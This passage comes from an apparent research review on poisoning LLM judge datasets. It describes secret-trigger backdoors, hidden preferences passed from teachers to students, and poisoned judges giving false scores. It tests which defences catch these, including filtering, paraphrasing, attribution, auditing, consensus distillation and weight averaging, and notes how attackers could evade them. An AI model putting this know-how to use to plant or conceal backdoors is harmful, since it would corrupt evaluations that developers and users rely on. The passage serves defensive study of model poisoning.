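Each figure comes from 100 trials, so even when a test raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Older methods did much worse. One that replaced words with synonyms raised a false alarm in 76% to 80% of five-question tests on models that had not trained on the marked text. A method that favours certain words, widely used to recognise AI-written text, left almost no detectable trace in either Llama student.

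A positive test on an open judge would be useful evidence that its training data included text from the marked teacher, but it would not show who had queried that teacher. A developer who trained a judge on a public dataset containing marked critiques would end up with a marked judge, even without an account with the provider. Only the provider, or someone it has told how, can run the test. A negative result would not rule the teacher out, because the provider may not mark its answers.

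Fingerprinting tools such as LLMmap identify the model that is answering, but the studies that tested them did not measure how well they can identify another model's teacher.

The mark is a mild backdoor, since Ma and colleagues describe it as a behaviour that "activates only on a secret trigger". It passed from a Qwen-based teacher to Llama students through text alone. Removing the words around the association or paraphrasing the text did not erase the mark, and paraphrasing made it easier to detect. The builder's questions never had to contain the trigger, because the provider wrote it into the answers.

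A dishonest provider could use the same method with a harmful association, but it is unknown whether that would bias a judge. The students in these tests only had to complete an association they had seen in training. In a poisoned judge, the association would have to override the judge's assessment of a response.

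## Whether inspection and independent sources catch what provenance checks miss

A judge dataset can have a complete and accurate history and still contain false verdicts or a hidden preference. Developers can inspect the data or the trained judge for poison. If they have several datasets, they can also train in a way that limits the influence of any one. Most tests of these defences used general language models rather than judges.

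### Filtering the data

Draganov and colleagues tested two main kinds of filter on their Phantom Transfer data, in which a teacher's hidden preference affects the wording of ordinary answers. One filter counts words. Leaving out a small term that prevents division by zero, it computes for each word $w$

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{\text{frequency of } w \text{ in the suspect dataset}}{\text{frequency of } w \text{ in a reference dataset}}$$

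and removes every record that contains a word with too high a ratio. The other filter is a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, which reads up to 1,000 records, describes any suspicious themes and then removes the records that match them.

The researchers also gave each filter information that a real developer wouldn't have. The word filter got a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and the language model got a full description of the attack and its target. For comparison, they ran the basic filters on BadMagick, a conventional backdoor dataset whose trigger is an odd inserted word. The table shows the share of records each filter flagged.

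| Records | Word filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagick, poisoned | 100% | 100% |
| BadMagick, clean | 0% | 6.0% |
| Hidden preference, basic filter | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Hidden preference, informed filter | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean version of the short answers, basic filter | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The word filter flagged the hidden-preference records barely more often than clean ones, and code formatting often triggered those flags. The basic language-model filter flagged the hidden-preference records less often than clean ones.

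Removing the flagged records did little to stop the attack. After the informed language model filtered the data, students named the teacher's target 47.7% of the time on average. The rate was 55.7% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the records instead, and 0.25% after clean training. With no filter, the average was about 51%, lower than with random removal, so differences of a few points may be noise.

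The BadMagick result is relevant to attacks that edit a judge dataset to add a rare trigger word, as the most effective *BadJudge* attack does. A word count takes almost no compute and should reveal a thousand records containing the same odd word. The result is less relevant to triggers based on a topic or a grammatical pattern. In another team's poisoned dataset, built around Israeli dishes, the informed word filter found none of the poisoned records, while the informed language model found all of them.

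Draganov and colleagues tried five further filters against the hidden-preference attack, which relies on a compromised teacher. One was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same four preferences. It stopped the pro-Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but the student still named the other three targets 34% to 56% of the time. The researchers didn't formally test whether human readers would notice patterns that the filters missed.

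### Comparing the critique with the score

An edited judge dataset may also contain critiques that don't match their scores, the kind of clue that exposed UltraFeedback's scoring fault. Tong and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to look for such mismatches in their poisoned judge's output. Llama flagged 26.25% of the judgments with the rare-word trigger and 77.5% of those without it, so a flagged judgment was more likely to be clean.

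ONION, a tool that detects words that make a text less predictable, did little better. It flagged 93.75% of the texts with the rare word, but also 82.5% of those without a trigger.

These checks examined one judgment or one text at a time, and the judge's ordinary scores were often unreliable. Someone reading the training data has more evidence, because the same odd word appears beside a score of 5 in hundreds of records. Tong and colleagues did not test that kind of search, and it would fail if the attacker rewrote the critiques to match the false scores.

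### Rewriting every answer

Draganov and colleagues also had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer in the poisoned datasets. This was the most effective of the six defences they tested on all the students, but students still named the target 35.9% of the time on average. The effect varied widely. In GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing led to a lower rate than random removal for Reagan (24% compared with 78%) but a higher rate for the UK (52% compared with 36%).

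Paraphrasing does not fully work, and a list of things people forget for a party suggests why. The pro-UK teacher wrote "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrase replaced the British "bin liners" with "trash bags" but kept the same three items, so any preference that affected the teacher's choice of items would remain.

The model that paraphrases the data must itself be trustworthy. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers had models with a favourite animal paraphrase sentences that were unrelated to the animal or contradicted the preference. GPT-4o-mini then filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on either kind of paraphrase still picked up preferences for dolphins and eagles. Blank and colleagues reproduced the effect with a preference for tigers by training Llama-3.1-8B on paraphrases of the Alpaca dataset. A developer who asked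 a compromised teacher to clean up a judge dataset could therefore add a hidden preference to it.

Paraphrasing is also awkward for judge data because it can change what the judge is supposed to assess. If a response gets a 3 for clumsy wording, a polished version may deserve a 4. Tong and colleagues reject defences that alter a judge's input, since judges have to assess style as well as content. Paraphrasing only the critiques might weaken a hidden preference, but a trigger in the response would still be paired with a false score.

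### Tracing a bias to its records

If a developer has already noticed that a judge favours a certain company, attribution methods might identify the training records to delete, because they estimate how much each record contributed to a chosen behaviour.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on number lists written by teacher models that favored particular animals. Ranking whole records separated influential from harmless data fairly well for Qwen2.5-3B, but only weakly for Llama-3.2-1B and hardly at all for OLMo-3-7B. Ranking individual tokens worked better. Training Qwen on only the top-ranked 10% of tokens gave it about as strong a preference for dogs as training it on the whole dataset.

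One possible explanation is that the influential tokens are few but spread over many records, so a developer would have to delete a lot of good data to remove them all. The strongest method in most tests compared the outputs of teachers with different favourite animals, but a developer who suspects a single teacher can't make that comparison.

### Questioning the finished model

Draganov and colleagues also audited students after training. In the simplest audit, they asked a student what its favourite thing was, whom or what it was loyal to, and what it should remember to mention or avoid. GPT-5 then read the answers and decided whether something was wrong with the model. They ran this audit on students with a constant preference for Reagan and students meant to favour Catholicism only when a prompt related to Reagan. The table shows how often GPT-5 raised an alarm.

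| Model | Constant preference | Conditional preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3, for comparison | 30% | 10% |

Questioning exposed the constant preference every time but was much less reliable for the conditional one. The only unpoisoned model in the comparison was Gemma-3, so the false-alarm rates for the other models are unknown.

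The alarms were also vague, so a developer would know that something was wrong with some of these models but not what it was. For the constant preference, GPT-5 correctly identified the attack as steering in 0% to 60% of audits, depending on the student, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. For the conditional preference, its explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

Two other audits did worse. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another assesses the conversation, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. In the other audit, the researchers wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. The results were mixed for the constant preference and worse for the conditional one.

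A judge trained only to write critiques and scores may not give useful answers to questions about its loyalties. A more natural test would have it grade the same answer twice with only a company's name changed. That could reveal a constant bias if the tester guessed the right company, but a rare-word trigger would be much harder to guess.

Someone who downloads a finished judge may have neither its training data nor a clean version to compare it with. Hughes and colleagues designed their benchmark for this situation and score each method on whether it recovers the planted trigger, but they assume the auditor knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They also found that poisoned models can become easier to jailbreak in general, so unexpected vulnerability to jailbreaks might be a warning sign.

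### Keeping only what several sources support

Inspection works only if the poison leaves a sign that someone can recognise. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a three-step training method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, that doesn't need such a sign. They assume that datasets collected separately for the same task will teach the same skill but have different faults.

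1. The developer keeps the datasets separate and fine-tunes one copy of the same base model on each. These copies are called source models below.
2. The developer discards the original answers and has the source models write new ones together. Before each token, every source model reads the same prompt and the answer so far, and a rule combines their probabilities.
3. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

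For a judge, the prompts would be grading requests and the new answers would be critiques and verdicts. If a dataset contained a trigger, some of the grading requests would contain it too. Training the new judge on those requests, paired with verdicts that the source models had produced together, might teach it to ignore the trigger.

The simplest way to combine the probabilities is the minimum rule. It takes the lowest probability that any source model $i$ gives to a token $v$, then rescales the results to add up to one:

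$$p_{\min}(v) = \frac{\min_i p_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i p_i(u)}$$

In an invented example, a response that deserves a 3 contains a trigger, and the verdict can only be "3" or "5".

| | "3" | "5" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Poisoned source model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Lower of the two | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Minimum rule, after rescaling | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

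The minimum rule makes the false verdict less likely than averaging does, but rescaling can undo the benefit. If the poisoned model gave "5" a probability of 0.95, the lower of the two models' probabilities would be 0.05 for "3" and 0.10 for "5". Rescaling would raise "5" to 0.67, higher than the 0.53 or so that averaging gives. Narang and colleagues give a similar example with three tokens, in which a token that only one source favours still ties with another for first place.

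Their second rule avoids this by comparing each fine-tuned model with the base model. It changes the base model's probability for a token only if all the source models moved it in the same direction, and then it uses the smallest of their changes. Suppose the base model gave "5" a probability of 0.15, the honest model lowered it to 0.10, and the poisoned one raised it to 0.95. The two models moved it in opposite directions, so the rule keeps the base model's 0.15.

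A third rule, called a quorum, requires support from a set number of source models rather than all of them. With three honest models, one poisoned model and a quorum of three, the rule takes the third-highest probability for each verdict. In the example, that gives "5" a probability of 0.10, the same as the honest models give it.

### What the consensus experiments found

In the first experiment, Narang and colleagues trained two Qwen3-8B source models to end every answer with a joke. They also trained one to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". After consensus training with the minimum rule, the fresh student ended 94.1% of its answers with a joke and used neither prefix in 320 answers.

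They then replaced the visible prefixes with hidden preferences for pandas and eagles, taught through number lists. With the second rule, the student kept the joke in 86.2% of answers. Its increases over the base model in how often it named each animal added up to only 0.55 percentage points.

A third experiment used a practical skill, identifying what a user wants from a short request. All four source models learned it, and one to three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The table shows how many of 80 medical answers were harmful.

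| Method | One harmful source of four | Two of four | Three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all the data together | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Average the source models' weights | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Change from the base model | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |

In the three consensus rows, the source models wrote the answers together. Fresh students trained on answers from the second rule did about as well, giving 2 to 4 harmful answers. These students correctly identified the user's request 86.4% to 87.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the base model.

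The second rule worked even with three harmful sources because it requires unanimous agreement, so the one harmless source could block the change. The rule also fell back on a safe base model, which gave only one harmful answer in 80. In a different test, with five harmful sources and one harmless source, the student gave 12 harmful medical answers out of 320, compared with 5 when the source models answered together.

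None of these experiments trained a judge, and none of the unwanted behaviours depended on a secret trigger. The harmful source models in the third experiment were all trained on the same data, as were the harmless ones, so their outputs were not independent datasets in the usual sense.

### Knowing which sources are separate

Narang and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the developer knows which source each example came from. That requires provenance, because one party can publish poisoned data under several names so that separate sources seem to agree. A developer could also miscount sources by accident. Counting Argilla's three versions of UltraFeedback as separate sources, for example, would give three votes to the same GPT-4 scores. Lineage records could prevent that mistake, but signatures would not expose one party posing as several, because one person can hold several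 keys.

The second assumption is that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. If $S_b$ is the set of sources that teach the benefit $b$ and $S_{c_i}$ is the set that teach the unwanted behaviour $c_i$, the assumption is

$$|S_b| > \max_i |S_{c_i}|$$

Even when this holds, the rules can remove something useful. When one of four sources didn't teach the joke, the minimum rule removed it from all 128 test answers, while a quorum of three kept it in 104. When two sources introduced the joke with different words, "Joke:" and "Humor:", the minimum rule kept it in only 5 of 128 answers. Adding a step that treats similar phrases as agreement raised this to 111.

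Judge datasets would be harder to combine. Some use scores from 1 to 5, some use scores from 1 to 10, and others record which of two responses is better, so a developer would first have to convert the verdicts to one format. Critiques can also describe the same fault in many ways, so they differ more than two labels for a joke do.

### When one teacher wrote every dataset

The second assumption can fail even when different teams made the datasets. GPT-4 wrote critiques for both the Feedback Collection and UltraFeedback. If it had a hidden bias toward one company, both datasets could have passed that bias on. The source models would then share it, and the consensus rules would keep it as if it were part of the task. Ordinary faults that all the datasets share, such as a bias toward long answers, would survive in the same way.

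Using teachers from different companies should reduce this risk if they don't share a hidden preference, though the teachers may have learned from one another. Draganov and colleagues gave Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 the same preference, then trained GPT-4.1 mini on an equal mixture of their answers. The student named Catholicism 44% of the time, the UK 44% and Reagan 22%, compared with 0% after clean training. They did not test a mixture of answers from one compromised teacher and one honest one.

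Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, start from the shared-teacher case and use agreement to find the hidden trait. A single teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each. They expect the trait to change every copy's weights in nearly the same way, while the skills needed for each task vary. With $\bar{\Delta}$ as the average change in the weights and $S$ as a matrix describing how much the changes differ between copies, they estimate the trait's direction as

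$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives less weight to whatever varies between tasks. The researchers can exaggerate the resulting direction to see what it does, or remove it from the model. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, exaggerating it made the model mention its favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. The researchers didn't need to know which animal to look for to use this method.

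The calculation produces a direction whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to interpret it. Judge datasets may also be too similar for the method to work well, because if they all teach grading, the most consistent change could be the ability to grade. A developer could avoid this by asking the suspected teacher for data on varied tasks, such as coding and translation. Egan and colleagues study only teachers and students that share a base model.

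### Averaging two poisoned judges

Tong and colleagues tested a way of combining models that takes less computation, this time on actual judges. They averaged the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, one that scores single responses and one that compares pairs. When the attacker had full access and used the rare-word trigger, averaging cut the attack success rate for single-response scoring from 93.8% to 0% and raised clean accuracy from 45.0% to 53.8%.

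Both judges were poisoned, so the defence did not need a clean one. According to the researchers, it works because halving each judge's contribution dilutes its backdoor. Further training on clean data also reduced attack success, to 6.25%, but it lowered clean accuracy to 35.0% and requires data the developer knows is clean.

Averaging weights worked less well for comparing pairs. Attack success fell from 95.0% to 58.8% with full access but rose from 31.2% to 46.2% with minimal access. These tests again used only 80 questions and the rare-word trigger. In Narang and colleagues' medical experiment, averaging also left much of the harmful advice in place when it came from most of the sources.

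An attacker who expects developers to merge judges could design a backdoor to survive merging. Tong and colleagues cite *BadMerging* (2024), a study of backdoor attacks on merged models, but did not test their defence against an attack adapted to it. Narang and colleagues also did not test sources that adapt their data to a known consensus rule. An attacker who controlled several public judge datasets could plant the same trigger in all of them, and a consensus rule might then preserve it.
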